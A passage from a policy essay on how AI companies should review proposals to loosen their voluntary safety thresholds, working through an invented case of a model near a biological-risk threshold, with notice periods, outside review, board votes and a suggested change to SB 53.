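Mowshowitz (2026) objects more broadly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread as other companies compete to match them, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate", and that the company speeds up the race towards superintelligence by leading it. If Mowshowitz is right, a 14-day experiment could do some harm by making two weeks seem like a normal wait. Lifland thinks the experiment would be valuable as practice. Both views are compatible with treating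 14 days as a trial of the mechanism and basing the real waiting period on how long a proper review takes.

### A model in the ambiguous zone

This invented example follows one model through the whole procedure. In January, a company publishes a numerical biological threshold, which a model reaches if it makes a novice at least twice as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task as the internet alone would. The company will treat the model as below the threshold only if a trial's entire 95% interval for this ratio lies below 2. If the interval includes 2, the company will keep the safeguards on.

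In June the company finishes a model that passes all the quick biology tests. The company can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold, so it releases the model with filters that block dangerous biology. Results from a wet-lab trial come out the following March and match those of the real 2025 trial. Success is about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 2, the company keeps the filters.

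By now many biologists are complaining about blocked questions. The product team proposes raising the limit from 2 to 3, which would put this model below the threshold. It cites a new study in which most novices failed at a later stage of making a weapon, so that extra success in the laboratory mattered less than the company had assumed. The reason is plausible and may be right. The proposal then goes through these steps:

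1. The safety officer classifies the change. A model that made success exactly 2.5 times as likely would trigger safeguards under the old limit but not the new one, so the change is a loosening. The January plan doesn't list it as an allowed change, and it needs a full review.
2. The old limit continues to apply to this model and to every model already in training. The product team can no longer gain an early release from the change.
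3. The company publishes both wordings, the reason and the trial result, and states that the current model would pass under the new limit. People have 60 days to comment. A virologist points out that the novices in the new study had no AI model, so the study can't show how hard the later stage is for someone who has one.
4. Outside reviewers receive the full data. They also find that the company had dismissed a similar study a year earlier, when its conclusion would have meant a stricter limit. They recommend keeping the limit at 2 until a trial covers the later stage with AI help.
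5. Board members with no financial stake vote on the recommendation and accept it. If they had approved the new limit, an outside group would have run a sealed test on the first model to which it applied.

The biologists still have a problem, but the company can help them without changing the threshold. It can give verified scientists access with some filters removed, as Anthropic already does for trusted users. It can also pay for better evidence. If the estimate stayed at 1.4, a new trial would need roughly 480 people, about three times as many as the real one, to bring the top of the interval below 2. At the real trial's cost per person, the new one would cost about $6 million.

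Suppose testers find during the comment period that a new laboratory tool makes the model much more helpful. The safety officer can require stricter filters the same day and publish the reasons afterwards, because the 60-day wait is meant to protect people from losing safeguards, and this change adds one.

A determined company could still avoid the procedure by repealing it first. It can make this harder by requiring the same notice and vote for repeal as for loosening a requirement, but a board that wrote a voluntary rule can usually override it. A legislature could close most of this gap by amending SB 53 to cover companies' voluntary safety policies and to require the justification 30 days before a looser rule takes effect, instead of up to 30 days after. The old rule would then remain binding while people examined the reasons for dropping it.
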